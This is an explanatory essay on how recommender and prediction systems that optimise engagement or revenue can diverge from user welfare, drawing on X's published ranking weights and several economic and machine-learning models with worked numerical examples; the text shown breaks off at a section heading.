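# When Recommender and Prediction Systems Optimise for Engagement or Revenue Instead of Accuracy

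## What these systems predict and what their operators want

A recommender system is software that chooses which items to show a person, and in what order. The items can be posts, videos, songs, products, hotels or news stories. Platforms use recommenders because they hold far more items than anyone could look through, and a screen fits only a few. To choose, the software needs predictions, which are estimates of something unknown that a model makes from data, such as the chance that a particular user will click on a particular video.

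Other prediction systems, such as weather forecasts and hospital models that estimate which patients are likely to return within a month, produce a number and leave the decision to a person. The prediction does good or harm mostly through that decision. Machine learning has made predictions less expensive to produce, but the operator (the company or institution that runs the system) decides what they are used for. An operator may want clicks, viewing time or commission, while the user may want to find a decent hotel or get to bed early.

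### How a recommender builds a list

Most large recommenders gather candidate items, predict how the user would react to each one, combine those predictions into a single score and sort by it. X, formerly Twitter, is the easiest to examine because it publishes its code. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, the company's 2023 release was the first time a major social media platform had published its engagement formula. X has released newer code several times in 2026. On 13 August it added the weights that the live system uses, according to Antipov's *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (2026).

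X says the candidates for its "For You" feed come from accounts the user follows and from the rest of the platform, where a retrieval model picks out posts. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an AI-assisted walkthrough of the August code, puts the pool at a few thousand posts. Scoring narrows the pool to 50 posts, of which 35 reach the user. The other 15 are spares that fill gaps when a later check removes something.

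In between, a model named Phoenix estimates how likely this user is to take each of many actions on each post. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* listed fifteen predicted signals in the January 2026 release, among them liking, replying, sharing, viewing time, muting and reporting. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* counts about sixty in the August code. The score is a weighted sum:

score = Σₖ wₖ × P(the user takes action k on this post)

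Social Media Today, passing on a Business Insider reporter's reading of the code, gave these approximate weights for August:

| Action the model predicts | Weight |
|---|---|
| Copying the post's link | 20 |
| Replying, quoting, or sending by direct message | 5 |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Reposting | 1 |
| Liking | 0.5 |
| Blocking the author | −31 |
| Tapping "not interested" | −43 |
| Muting the author | −59 |
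| Reporting the post | −234 |

Each weight multiplies the predicted chance that a particular viewer will take an action, such as liking or reporting the post. The sum doesn't count likes already received, so the widely repeated claim that one report cancels 468 likes is wrong, as *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains. The weights on rare actions such as reports are large partly because their small probabilities would otherwise have almost no effect on the total.

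In an invented example, a viewer has a 20% chance of liking one post and no chance of responding to it in any other way, so it scores 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.10. Another post has only a 4% chance of a like, but also a 2% chance of a reply and a 0.5% chance of a copied link. It scores 0.02 + 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.22 and ranks higher. If there is also a 0.3% chance that the viewer taps "not interested" on the second post, its score falls by about 0.13 and it ranks below the first.

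After computing the sum, the system makes several adjustments. An author's second post in the same feed keeps 62.5% of its score, the third keeps 43.75%, and later posts keep less, down to a floor of 25%. Posts from accounts the viewer does not follow lose a quarter of their score. The ad-placement code, which X (2026) expanded in its May release, can then reorder ordinary posts so that ads appear only beside suitable ones. A chronological feed skips nearly all of these steps and shows posts from followed accounts, newest first, with no predicted ranking.

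### Targets, objectives and proxies

The formula contains two separate choices. A target is a quantity the model learns to predict, and here each action is a target. The objective is the quantity the operator tries to maximise when it acts on the predictions, which here is the weighted sum. A model can estimate from data how likely a viewer is to reply, but X had to decide that a reply should count for ten times as much as a like, because data alone cannot settle that. X keeps revising such weights. Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, follows each release with the help of an AI model and reports that the weight on "not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −55.72 in early December. Mick also reports that the weight on a like rose from 0.5 to 0.708 over the same period, so the penalty measured in likes fell slightly, from about 86 to 79. Because the weights changed, a viewer's feed could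 have changed even if every predicted reaction stayed the same.

Most of these actions are forms of engagement, meaning recorded behaviour on a platform, such as clicks, likes, watch time and return visits. Engagement often serves as a proxy, or measurable substitute, for user welfare, which is hard to measure. User welfare means how well off users are by their own considered judgement. Economists distinguish revealed preferences, which are inferred from people's choices, from stated preferences, which people report when asked. The two often disagree, and neither is quite the same as welfare.

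In *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, Lerman (2026) argues that the gap between engagement and welfare is systematic. Quick emotional reactions are more frequent than considered judgements and vary less from person to person, so they are easier to predict, and a system built around predictable behaviour will favour whatever triggers them. On this account, nobody has to intend the result, because the software is working as designed. The argument is based on psychology, not on measurements of any one platform. X complicates it somewhat by giving a large negative weight to tapping "not interested", which is a deliberate act.

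Another weakness of proxies is that people learn to produce them. A model can still predict baited replies well, but they no longer indicate what X wanted replies to stand for. According to Mick, X responded in November by adding labels for posts that fish for replies, shares or clicks. X says that predicted replies no longer count towards the rank of a post with the reply label, though Mick could not confirm that the last setting needed for this was switched on.

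Behavioural data can also omit the time and money a choice required. In *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, Uğurel and Yabe (2026) describe someone who follows an influencer's tip to a highly rated restaurant across town, sits in traffic, and leaves wishing they had gone to a café nearby. A log of visits records this trip as a success. Uğurel and Yabe define welfare as net utility, the benefit of the outing minus the time and money spent getting there, and compare it with the net utility of what the user would have chosen unaided. If a recommendation would probably leave the user worse off than their own choice, Uğurel and Yabe would have the system recommend something safer or nothing.

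### Measuring accuracy

Predictive accuracy is how closely a model's predictions match what happens, on the target it was given. Several methods can score it, and they reward different things. Suppose a user would click items A, B and C with probabilities of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10.

Average error is the typical distance between prediction and outcome. A common version, used in the Netflix Prize contest to predict film ratings, is the square root of the average squared error. A click is recorded as 1 and no click as 0, so even a forecaster who knows that the true chance of a click is 0.30 will have some error on every case. A "perfectly accurate" model here means one that gives the correct chance that each person will click, even though it cannot predict exactly who will.

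Measures of ranking quality depend on the order of the predicted scores, not their size. Precision at k is the share of the top k items that the user clicked or otherwise responded to. Normalised discounted cumulative gain, or NDCG, gives more weight to responses near the top. In its usual form, a click in position i counts for 1/log₂(i + 1), so first place is worth 1, second 0.63 and third 0.5. Dividing the total by the highest total any ordering could have reached gives a result between 0 and 1.

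A model is calibrated if events it gives a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. A calibrated model can still be useless for ranking. If three items have true probabilities of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, a model that predicts 0.20 for each is right on average but gives no reason to put any of them first. A model that predicts 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05 ranks them correctly but halves every probability. This second error matters in a formula like X's, which adds up the probabilities of different actions. If a model mistakenly doubles every reply probability, the ranking changes as if someone had doubled the weight on replies.

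All of these scores depend on the target. Uğurel and Yabe point out that click-through rate, precision at k and NDCG are normally used as if users' behaviour showed whether they were satisfied. A model can score perfectly on each of them even if nobody has checked whether users were satisfied.

### One set of predictions, three rankings

Suppose the model's click chances for A, B and C are exactly right. Suppose also that each item has a known value to the user if clicked, and a known commission for the operator if clicked. Multiplying through gives the expected amounts:

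| Item | Click chance | Value to user if clicked | Commission if clicked | Expected user value | Expected revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 1 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.20 | 4 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.10 | 2 | 5 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

The same predictions produce a different ranking for each objective. Ranking by clicks gives A, B, C. Ranking by expected user value gives B, A, C, and ranking by expected revenue gives C, A, B.

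A more accurate model does not always lead to a better outcome. Suppose an older model had estimated the click chances of A, B and C at 0.26, 0.21 and 0.12, and engineers replaced it with the perfect one. The average error in the estimates would drop to zero. But both models produce the same rankings: A, B, C by clicks; B, A, C by user value; and C, A, B by revenue. Whichever objective the operator chooses, the user sees the same list as before.

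A system can also predict the wrong quantity accurately. If the operator ranks by clicks, A comes first, and when the screen has room for only one item, the user gets an expected value of 0.30 when 0.80 was available. Better click prediction cannot fix this and may make the result worse for the user. A cruder model that underestimated A's click probability at 0.15 would have put B first and, by accident, served the user better.

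An operator can also use accurate predictions to benefit itself and leave the user worse off. Ranking by revenue puts C first. With one slot, the operator earns 0.50 instead of the 0.20 it would earn from B, and the user gets 0.20 instead of 0.80. Steering means ranking an option higher because it earns the operator more, rather than because it suits the user better.

A feed that puts A first and a feed that puts C first may look equally bad from outside. The difference would show if both operators were given the column of user values. The operator that used clicks only because it had no better measure would put B first, while the operator that wanted commission would keep C first. Better measurement would therefore not improve the second feed, which would change only if the operator's earnings or the law changed.

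In practice, users who notice that they keep getting C may leave, which gives even an operator that earns commissions some reason to move B up. The conflict also depends on the numbers in the example. If the commissions had been 1, 4 and 2, ranking by revenue would have matched ranking by user value. The arithmetic alone therefore cannot show how often the interests of operators and users conflict.

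### How the operator gets paid

Operators that depend on advertising sell their users' attention. Their income is roughly the number of ads shown times the price of each, and longer or more frequent visits leave room for more ads. Some advertisers pay only when a user clicks or buys, so income can depend on those actions too. The Knight First Amendment Institute states that companies tune feeds for session length, engagement and return visits because these represent attention they can sell, and concludes that feeds serve advertisers first and users second. That conclusion claims more than the incentive alone shows, since operators cannot sell the attention of users who have left. If every click in the example brought in the same advertising income, ranking the items by revenue would give A, B, C, and the operator would have no financial reason to notice that clicks are a poor proxy.

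A subscription service collects a fixed fee from each subscriber. An extra hour of viewing adds nothing to that month's income and costs a little to deliver. The operator makes money when people renew, so watch time matters as a sign that they will stay. If people renew because of the value they got, the operator's best ranking is B, A, C, the same as the user's. In theory, this is the best of the arrangements for users, but people can also stay subscribed out of habit or because they forget to cancel, and they pay the same fee as satisfied subscribers.

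An operator that charges commission earns money when a customer completes a purchase or booking. The expected revenue from showing an item is the probability of a purchase times the price times the commission rate, so an expensive item, or one whose seller pays a higher rate, can outrank a better match. This pulls the system directly towards C. Many companies combine revenue models. For example, a shop that takes commission may also sell advertising space in its search results, and a subscription service may offer a cheaper tier with ads.

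### What each kind of evidence can show

Theory can show which conditions put accuracy and welfare at odds, but not how common those conditions are. Offline evaluation scores a model on past data without showing its output to anyone, while a live test, or A/B test, is a randomised comparison of two versions of a system on real users. Comparing the two kinds of result shows whether measured accuracy carries over into behaviour. Field trials can show whether acting on a prediction improved health, grades or sales. Platforms can experiment on very large numbers of their users, but they choose what to measure and what to publish. Outside researchers choose their own outcomes, but usually have smaller samples and less control over the feed. Surveys record what people say they prefer, and people can be wrong about what they prefer. Observing deployed rankings can reveal that they favour options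 that pay more, but seldom why. Laboratory tests of language models, which are programs that generate text, can isolate the effect of a particular reward, but in a setting much simpler than a market. Company and court documents are often the best evidence of what an operator intended, but they come mostly from companies that have been sued or had documents leaked.

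## The theory of when a better prediction makes a better decision

*Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018) describes recent progress in machine learning as a fall in the cost of prediction, which is one ingredient of a decision. When an ingredient gets cheaper, people use more of it, and whatever they combine it with often becomes more valuable. Here the other ingredient is judgement, which the paper defines narrowly as the work of finding out the reward from each action in each situation that might arise.

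In their example, a bank that knows whether a card payment is fraudulent knows whether to approve it. A bank that puts the chance of fraud at 5% also needs to know how much it would lose by approving a fraudulent payment and by turning away an honest customer. Doctors face the same problem when a liver mass seen on a scan has a one-in-three chance of being malignant. Whether to do a biopsy depends on how bad a missed cancer would be compared with a needless procedure.

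The model assumes that only people can supply these payoffs. Recommenders now infer some of them from behaviour, which weakens the assumption but reintroduces the problem that revealed preferences can differ from welfare.

The weights in X's ranking formula are judgement in this sense. One large difference is that X sets the weights but the viewer gets the feed, whereas in the economists' model the person who works out the payoffs also receives them.

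### When prediction and judgement need each other

An example with invented numbers shows how the two ingredients interact in this model. A safe action always yields 6. A risky action yields either 10 or 0, depending on which of two equally likely situations arises. At first the decision-maker does not know the risky action's payoff in either situation, and 10 and 0 are equally likely in each.

| What the decision-maker has | Best choice | Expected payoff |
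|---|---|---|
| Neither prediction nor judgement | Safe, because the risky action averages 5 | 6 |
| A perfect forecast of the situation | Safe, because the risky action still averages 5 | 6 |
| Knowledge of the payoffs in both situations | Risky only if it pays 10 in both, a one-in-four chance | 7 |
| Both | Risky if it pays 10 in the situation that is coming, a one-in-two chance | 8 |

The forecast is worth nothing to someone who does not know the payoffs, and it is worth 1 to someone who does.

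However, judgement takes time, and delay reduces a decision's value. If working out one payoff uses up more than a quarter of that value, nobody in this example does it, and even a perfect forecast is worthless. As judgement gets quicker, the forecast at first becomes more valuable, because it shows which situation is worth thinking about. The forecast's value peaks at about 1.17, when working out a payoff uses up around 6% of the decision's value. It falls back to 1 when judgement takes no time, because a person who can easily think through both situations has less need to know which one is coming.

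Agrawal and colleagues prove the general version, in which prediction and judgement are complements, meaning that more of one raises the value of the other, until judgement becomes very easy. After that they are substitutes. When many situations are possible, judgement also becomes more valuable as forecasts cover more of them, because knowing the payoffs can then change the action in more cases.

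Better prediction makes noticing hidden costs more valuable and noticing hidden opportunities less so. *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018) treats these abilities as separate kinds of judgement. Without a forecast, a cautious person sticks with the safe action, and only noticing a hidden opportunity can change that choice. Given a reliable forecast that conditions are good, the person would take the risk, so judgement can change the decision only by revealing a hidden cost.

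This is awkward for recommenders because better click prediction raises the value of the information that behavioural data tend to miss, such as the traffic on the way to the restaurant in Uğurel and Yabe's example.

People may not supply that information either. In the same model, someone who oversees many decisions gets worse at judging each one. Their best response is to concentrate on the highest-stakes decisions and leave the rest to the machine, even where human judgement would have improved the outcome.

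### What a signal is worth

The next example, also invented, shows the difference between a signal's accuracy and its value. An app can book a non-refundable hotel room for a user. There is a 60% chance that the room turns out well and the user gains 10, and a 40% chance that it turns out badly and the user loses 20. Not booking has a value of 0. With no further information, booking has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, so the app should not book.

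Now the app gets a signal, "good" or "bad", which is correct with probability *a* whichever way the room would turn out. If the app books only on a good signal, the user expects

0.6 × *a* × 10 − 0.4 × (1 − *a*) × 20 = 14*a* − 8.

The app can ignore the signal and book nothing, so the signal is worth max(0, 14*a* − 8). Below about 57% accuracy it is worth nothing, because even a favourable signal leaves too much risk. At 80% it is worth 3.2, and at 100% it is worth 6.

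A signal has value only if at least one of its readings would change the decision. A forecaster who calls every room good is right 60% of the time but has no value. A signal that is right 58% of the time for both good and bad rooms is less accurate but has a small value (0.12), because a good reading justifies a booking that the app would not otherwise make.

So far the app has acted on the user's payoffs. Suppose it acts on the operator's instead. The operator also gains 10 from a good booking but loses only 5 from a bad one, perhaps through complaints and lost custom. Without a signal, the operator's expected payoff from booking is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5 = 4, so the app books. Booking after a bad signal adds 6(1 − *a*) − 2*a* = 6 − 8*a* to the operator's expected payoff, where the first term is the gain from good rooms and the second is the loss from bad ones. This amount is positive when accuracy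 is below 75%, so the app then books despite the bad signal.

| Accuracy of the signal | User's payoff if the user's interests decide | User's payoff if the operator's interests decide | Operator's payoff when it decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | −2 | 4 |
| 60% | 0.4 | −2 | 4 |
| 70% | 1.8 | −2 | 4 |
| 80% | 3.2 | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| 100% | 6 | 6 | 6 |

As the model's accuracy rises from 50% to 75%, the user's payoff stays at −2, which is worse than having no app. Just past 75%, it jumps to about 2.5. From there on, the operator uses the signal exactly as the user would want, although it still cares much less about the user's losses than the user does. Good enough prediction can therefore make up for a partial conflict of interest.

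Better accuracy cannot make up for a complete mismatch between the operator's incentives and the user's interests. If the operator earns a commission of 1 even when the room is bad, it books the room after every signal, however accurate the forecast is. Even a perfect forecast would then leave the user at −2 when 6 was available.

### Better forecasts or more places

Schools, clinics and job centres often use predictions to decide who gets something scarce, such as tutoring. They could spend money on improving the model or on helping more people. *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Perdomo, 2024) compares these options using the prediction-access ratio. This is the welfare gained from a small increase in the share of people served, divided by the welfare gained from an equally small improvement in prediction.

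In the simplest version, the benefit that each person would get from help follows a bell curve with average μ and standard deviation σ. The model explains a share γ² of the variance in those benefits, so γ is the correlation between forecast and actual benefit. The planner helps the share α of people with the highest forecasts. Averaged over the whole population, the benefit is

V = αμ + γσφ(z),

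where z is the cut-off on a standard bell curve that leaves a share α above it, and φ(z) is the height of the curve at that point. The first term is what a lottery would achieve, and the second is what targeting adds.

A small increase in α adds benefit at the rate μ + γσz, which is the expected benefit to the next person in line. A small increase in γ adds benefit at the rate σφ(z). Dividing one by the other gives

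prediction-access ratio = (μ + γσz) / (σφ(z)).

When the share of people served, α, is small, φ(z) is close to αz. If the average benefit μ is also small compared with σ, the ratio is roughly γ/α, where γ is the square root of the variance explained. Improving the model only changes who gets the existing places, so it gains little when places are few. Adding a place gives another person the full benefit of the programme.

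If a model explains 1% of the variance, γ is 0.1. When 1% of people are served, the shortcut of dividing γ by the share served gives 0.1/0.01 = 10, which favours serving more people. In a population of 10,000, going from 100 places to 200 adds about 22 units of benefit, where a unit is one standard deviation of individual benefit. Raising γ from 0.10 to 0.11 instead adds less than 3. When 30% are served, the shortcut gives 0.1/0.3 = 0.33, which favours better prediction.

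The second figure is less certain, because Perdomo proves the shortcut only for programmes that serve fewer than 5% of people, and even there only to within a factor of four. With an average benefit near zero, the full formula gives about 8.7 at 1% served and 0.15 at 30%, so the shortcut gets the direction right in both cases. If the average benefit is instead half a standard deviation, the ratios become about 27 and 1.6, and adding places beats better prediction even at 30%.

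The ratio does not include costs. If 100 more places cost 25 times as much as improving the model, a ratio of 10 does not justify buying them. Perdomo treats these costs as known, and counts the privacy people lose when a planner collects more data about them as a cost of prediction.

The analysis also assumes that the help benefits a large part of the population. This rules out cases such as invasive medical tests, where a forecast is useful partly because it spares people the test would harm. It also assumes that the statistical model is right and that the planner can predict how much each person would benefit, which is harder than predicting who is at risk. In a second version of the model, where the benefit is all or nothing, such as finding a job, the case for adding places is even stronger, as long as the programme reaches few of the people it could help.

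None of this transfers easily to a feed, which already serves every user and is short of screen space instead.

Many public programmes try to find the people in most need, even if others would benefit more. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, adapt the ratio to that goal and measure success by the share of the worst-off group that a programme finds. In their model, better prediction matters most when the forecasts explain almost none or almost all of the variance. For most programmes in between, a small increase in the share of people checked finds more of the group than an equal increase in the share of variance explained. They prove this, for example, when the forecasts explain between 15% and 85% of the variance and the programme can check no more people than there are in the group.

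Part of the effect at the low end comes from using variance explained as the unit. Going from 0% to 1% raises the correlation from 0 to 0.1, while going from 25% to 26% raises it only from 0.50 to 0.51.

Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues then used records of about 274,500 German jobseekers to predict how long each would stay unemployed. Their model explained 15% of the variance, a typical figure for predictions about people's lives. About 15% of spells lasted more than a year, the German definition of long-term unemployment. To find three-quarters of these cases, an office would have to screen roughly 40% of jobseekers. A decision tree small enough to fit on a sheet of paper did only 1–8% worse than the full model at finding the long-term cases. The test used past records, so it did not measure whether an office could help the people it found.

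### Knowing who will fail but not what would help

A forecast can correctly identify who needs help without showing what help they need. *On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction* (Liu, Barocas and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a college that wants fewer students to drop out. Some students work too many hours and need money, while others never learned the necessary calculus and need tutoring. Both problems lower midterm grades, so the grades may predict dropout well but cannot show which problem a student has.

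Sixteen students are enough to illustrate their two-cause model. Each student has a one-in-four chance of needing money and, independently, a one-in-four chance of needing tutoring, and stays only if free of both problems. On average, 9 students have neither problem, 3 need only money, 3 need only tutoring and 1 needs both. The college can take one action per student, and each action costs half of what keeping a student is worth.

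- A perfect forecast of dropout identifies the 7 students who will leave. Tutoring all 7 costs 3.5 and keeps 3, so the college does better to do nothing, and the forecast is worth 0.
- A survey about paid work finds the 4 students who need money. Aid for all 4 costs 2 and keeps 3, for a net gain of 1.
- A check that finds only the students for whom money is the sole obstacle leads to aid for 3. It costs 1.5 and keeps 3, for a net gain of 1.5.

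The order by usefulness is the reverse of the order by predictive accuracy.

Liu and colleagues prove a general result for cases where outcomes and causes are all yes-or-no. If the college can learn only one yes-or-no fact about each student, a perfect forecast of the outcome is the best choice regardless of what actions cost only if the same action would rescue every student who is going to fail. Even when the college can learn several facts, the best set usually does not include the forecast.

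The theorem is about whether a decision is the best one, and a decision that isn't the best can still be useful. If each action in the example costs a tenth of what a student is worth, tutoring all 7 would cost 0.7 of a student's worth and keep 3 students. The result also assumes that the college knows exactly how the causes combine. It matters most where there are several costly remedies. A Wisconsin school that learns a pupil may drop out, for example, still has to find out why. A judge setting bail mainly chooses between release and detention, so a forecast of whether the defendant will return to court bears directly on the choice.

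### The cost of waiting for accuracy

More data usually make a forecast about an individual more accurate, but collecting them takes time. *The Hidden Cost of Waiting for Accurate Predictions* (Shirali, Procaccia and Abebe, 2025) models a planner who watches a group over many periods. In each period, every person has a fixed chance of "failing", such as by losing a home or leaving school, and the planner can no longer help anyone who has failed.

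Say 20 of 100 students each have a 50% chance of leaving every term, while the other 80 will certainly stay. The college has 10 places on a programme that always works. Using a rough early forecast, it gives 7 of the places to at-risk students and prevents about 7 departures. If it waits two terms for a perfect forecast, only about 5 at-risk students will remain, so it can prevent only about 5 departures. If the perfect forecast took only one term, about 10 would remain and waiting would be the better choice.

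Departures also make the remaining students harder to rank, because those at highest risk are the easiest to tell apart from the rest and they leave first. Shirali and colleagues show that the ranking of those who remain can get worse even while the forecast for each individual improves. Each further round of data adds less benefit, while departures do more damage when risk varies more within the group, so a planner has more reason to act early when risk varies widely. The same is true when the budget is large, because a planner who can help many people has less need to pick them precisely.

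They also derive the latest time at which a planner who must spend the whole budget at once should act, assuming that help always works. This time is half the total time plus a correction that can be large. With help available for one person in ten, the formula rules out waiting until the end only if there are at least 17 periods, even under the most unequal risks the model allows. It therefore cannot rule out waiting until the end in a programme with four yearly decisions.

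Simulations by Shirali and colleagues, which use dropout rates from a US study of pupils that began in 1988, offer some support for acting early when the time span is shorter. As before, the best time to help came earlier when budgets were larger or risks more unequal. But the model assumes each person's risk stays constant, and Shirali and colleagues say their results do not favour early or late action in any particular setting.

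### When competitors all improve

Up to this point there has been a single forecaster. Jagadeesan, Jordan and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Bayes Risk Can Yield Reduced Social Welfare Under Competition*, study several providers that compete for users, each of whom picks a provider that gives them the right answer. ("Bayes risk" is the lowest error rate that any one model could achieve with the available data.)

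In the simplest example, 60% of users need answer 1, 40% need answer 0, and three providers cannot tell the two groups apart. The most accurate choice for any single provider is to give everyone answer 1, which is wrong for 40% of users. But if all three did that, each would get a third of the market, and any one of them could get 40% by switching to answer 0. So one switches, every user can find a provider with the right answer, and the overall error rate is zero.

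Then better data split the users into two equal groups. In the first group, 60% need answer 0. In the second, 80% need answer 1. A single provider can now cut its error rate from 40% to 30%. With three competing providers, the first group still gets both answers, because a provider that alone serves the 40% minority wins more than the third of the group it would get by agreeing with its rivals. In the second group, a provider that switched to answer 0 would win only 20% of users, so all three give answer 1 and nobody serves the users who need answer 0. The market's overall error rate rises from 0 to 10%.

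When providers are equally popular and there are two possible answers, the market serves a minority only if the minority's share of the group exceeds one divided by the number of providers. Better data can push a minority's share below that threshold.

Jagadeesan and colleagues found similar reversals when simulated providers competed to classify 50,000 small photographs with the help of older image-recognition models. With five or eight providers, users did better when every provider relied on AlexNet than when every provider relied on ResNet50, a stronger model. With three or four providers, users did better with ResNet50.

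Competition still helped in the three-provider example, where the error rate was 10% rather than the 30% a single provider would leave. It also helped in the simulations in *A Market for Accuracy* (Einav and Rosenfeld, 2025), where the share of users with at least one accurate provider rose quickly and reached its maximum with only a few firms. Einav and Rosenfeld mainly vary the number of competitors, while Jagadeesan and colleagues vary data quality, so the two sets of results are compatible. *A Market for Accuracy* also finds that a firm with rivals can gain customers by giving up some overall accuracy to be right where the others are wrong.

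Both models apply only if users can recognise a correct answer and switch services freely. That may be plausible for maps or search engines, but it is much less plausible for a social network, where leaving means losing contact with people and there may be no correct answer to recognise.

### The conditions for a better prediction to help

Taken together, these models imply that a more accurate prediction leaves people better off when:

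- at least one reading of the new prediction leads to a different action from the old one;
- whoever decides knows what each action pays, including costs that the data leave out;
- the decision-maker loses something when the user loses (in the booking example, even a tiny loss is enough if the signal is accurate enough, but a gain never is);
- the prediction helps to choose between the available actions, or there is only one action worth considering;
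- there are enough places to act on it, and the same money would not do more good by paying for extra places;
- it arrives while the people who need help can still get it;
- where providers compete, someone still finds it worthwhile to serve the users for whom the most common answer is wrong.

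## Models of systems that maximise engagement or revenue

A commercial platform will struggle to meet two of those conditions. It may not know what its choices are worth to the user, or it may know but earn more by choosing something else. Even a platform that wants to serve its users well can do a lot of damage if it lacks that knowledge.

### An impulsive self and a reflective self

Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, quote a 2012 blog post in which Google took more YouTube viewing as a sign that viewers were "happier with the content they've found". Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, show how that inference can fail even when the platform cares only about its users' happiness. They compare the platform to a party host who refills an empty bowl of potato chips. The guests may have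 loved the chips or may have been hoping someone would take the bowl away.

In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a user views items one after another and has two selves that want different things. The reflective self gets an average value v from each item and gives up W, the value of whatever else the user could have done in that time. After each item, it is still interested with probability q. Once it loses interest, further items are worth nothing to it. The impulsive self reacts faster and does not plan ahead. Each item has a probability p, called the content's "moreishness", of hooking the impulsive self, in which case the user goes on to the next item without making a decision. The reflective self can end the session only after an item that fails to hook the impulsive one.

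The reflective self stays interested for 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. After that the user would like to leave, but gets through another p/(1 − p) items on average, each at a cost of W. The totals are:

utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p), or zero if that is negative

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Utility cannot fall below zero because the reflective self knows what a visit will be like and decides whether to begin one. With W = 1, the formulas give these results:

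| Content | v | q | p | Session length | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| More moreish | 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| Interesting for longer | 2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| Interesting for longer, but worse | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 11 | 1 |

Raising p from 0.5 to 0.8 makes sessions 50% longer and removes three-quarters of the user's benefit. Sessions continue to lengthen until p reaches 5/6, where the average session is 10 items and the user gains nothing. Above 5/6, the user quits. An engineer watching session lengths would see them improve steadily and then see the user suddenly leave. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a platform can change only moreishness, the content that produces the longest sessions always leaves the user with zero utility.

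All three changes in the table would count as successes in a live test that compared session lengths. Two of them would look identical, at 11 items, although one leaves the user with 9 and the other with 1. The bottom row could describe someone trying to pair earphones with a phone, who would stop after one good video but keep searching after a string of poor ones. A larger test or a better model of session length would not help, because the difference does not show up in session length.

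Moreish items can also be more valuable to the user. If v is 2 + p and q is still 0.8, the user is best off when p is about 0.55, where utility is 6.5 and the average session is 6.2 items. Up to that point, engagement and utility rise together. A platform that maximises engagement will raise p further, to 0.9, where the average session is 14.5 items and the user gets no benefit.

Engagement is a safe guide if no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. Kleinberg and colleagues derive a bound on how much users lose when a platform maximises engagement. If every item is worth 2 and p never exceeds 0.1, the loss is at most about 0.22 per session. A platform therefore needs to find out what kind of content it has. They suggest using surveys to check engagement data, since a platform can never collect enough survey answers to replace that data. If satisfaction rises with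 session length at first and then falls, the content is probably valuable but too moreish. If many people leave as soon as the feed suggests a break, they probably wanted to leave already.

Offering users more choice can leave them worse off. When a page shows several previews, any one of them can draw in the user's impulsive self. If each independently has a 10% chance of doing so, there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten will. Maximising engagement therefore tends to lead to longer menus than the user would want, though Kleinberg and colleagues also construct a case in which it leads to shorter ones.

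By assumption, the model counts a person's enjoyment of half an hour of mindless scrolling only if their reflective self approves. A reader who thinks impulsive pleasures have some value will find less harm in the table's second row, although probably not in its fourth.

### Clicks do not show how much people care

Engagement data can mislead even when users have no inner conflict, because a click counts the same whether the user mildly likes an item or loves it. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) analyses a model in which a platform recommends two items on each visit, and the user picks one of them or does something else. Popular items have a base value of 1 to everyone. Niche items have a base value of −1 to most users, but a few users love them enough to bring the average to zero. If one user in 200 loves niche items, a niche item has a base value of 199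 to that user. The model also adds random variation in taste for each item, so ordinary users occasionally pick niche items too.

If niche lovers are rare enough, the platform gets the most picks by showing two popular items every time. Besbes and colleagues compare this with a policy that starts with one popular and one niche item, and switches to two popular items if the user's choices suggest they are not a niche lover. The table compares the mixed policy with the popular-only one. The discount factor is the weight the platform gives each visit relative to the one before, so at 0 only the present visit counts, and at 0.99 all visits together count as much as 100 present ones.

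| Discount factor | Change in engagement | Change in utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10.6% | +29.3% |
| 0.9 | −1.2% | +51.1% |
| 0.99 | −0.12% | +53.4% |
| 0.999 | −0.011% | +53.7% |

At a discount factor of 0.99, the platform loses 0.12% of engagement and its users gain 53.4% in utility. The loss is small because an ordinary user still picks something on 76% of mixed visits, compared with 84% of popular-only visits, and the mixed visits stop after an average of about 1.1.

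Nearly all of the average gain goes to the few niche lovers, while everyone else loses a little. The percentages also come from a limiting case in which the share of niche lovers shrinks towards zero and their love of the niche grows without bound. When the share is small but fixed, the conflict can disappear, because a niche lover who can see niche items picks something on practically every visit, which raises engagement. By the model's formulas, at a discount factor of 0.99, the mixed policy also produces more engagement once niche lovers make up more than about 0.6% of users. Besbes and colleagues ran simulations with a smoother spread of tastes and a platform that did not know the spread in advance. Engagement and utility again conflicted only when few enough users liked niche items.

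So the model gives good reason to explore a little, which has almost no downside for a patient platform, but weaker reason to expect that patient platforms will fail to do so.

*Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2025) models users who choose items by a weighted mix of two scores, one for enrichment and one for temptation. An additional recommendation can do harm, because a tempting item can draw the user away from a better one. Recommending only enriching items can also fail, because people may not get around to them; one of the three researchers ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* from Netflix by post and returned it unwatched four months later. In the paper's simulations, ranking by clicks was better for users than ranking by enrichment when the alternatives off the platform were, on average, less enriching and more tempting than the items on it, because it kept people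 away from those alternatives. When the alternatives were on average more enriching and less tempting, such as studying for an exam, ranking by clicks did harm by keeping people on the platform.

### What the proxy leaves out

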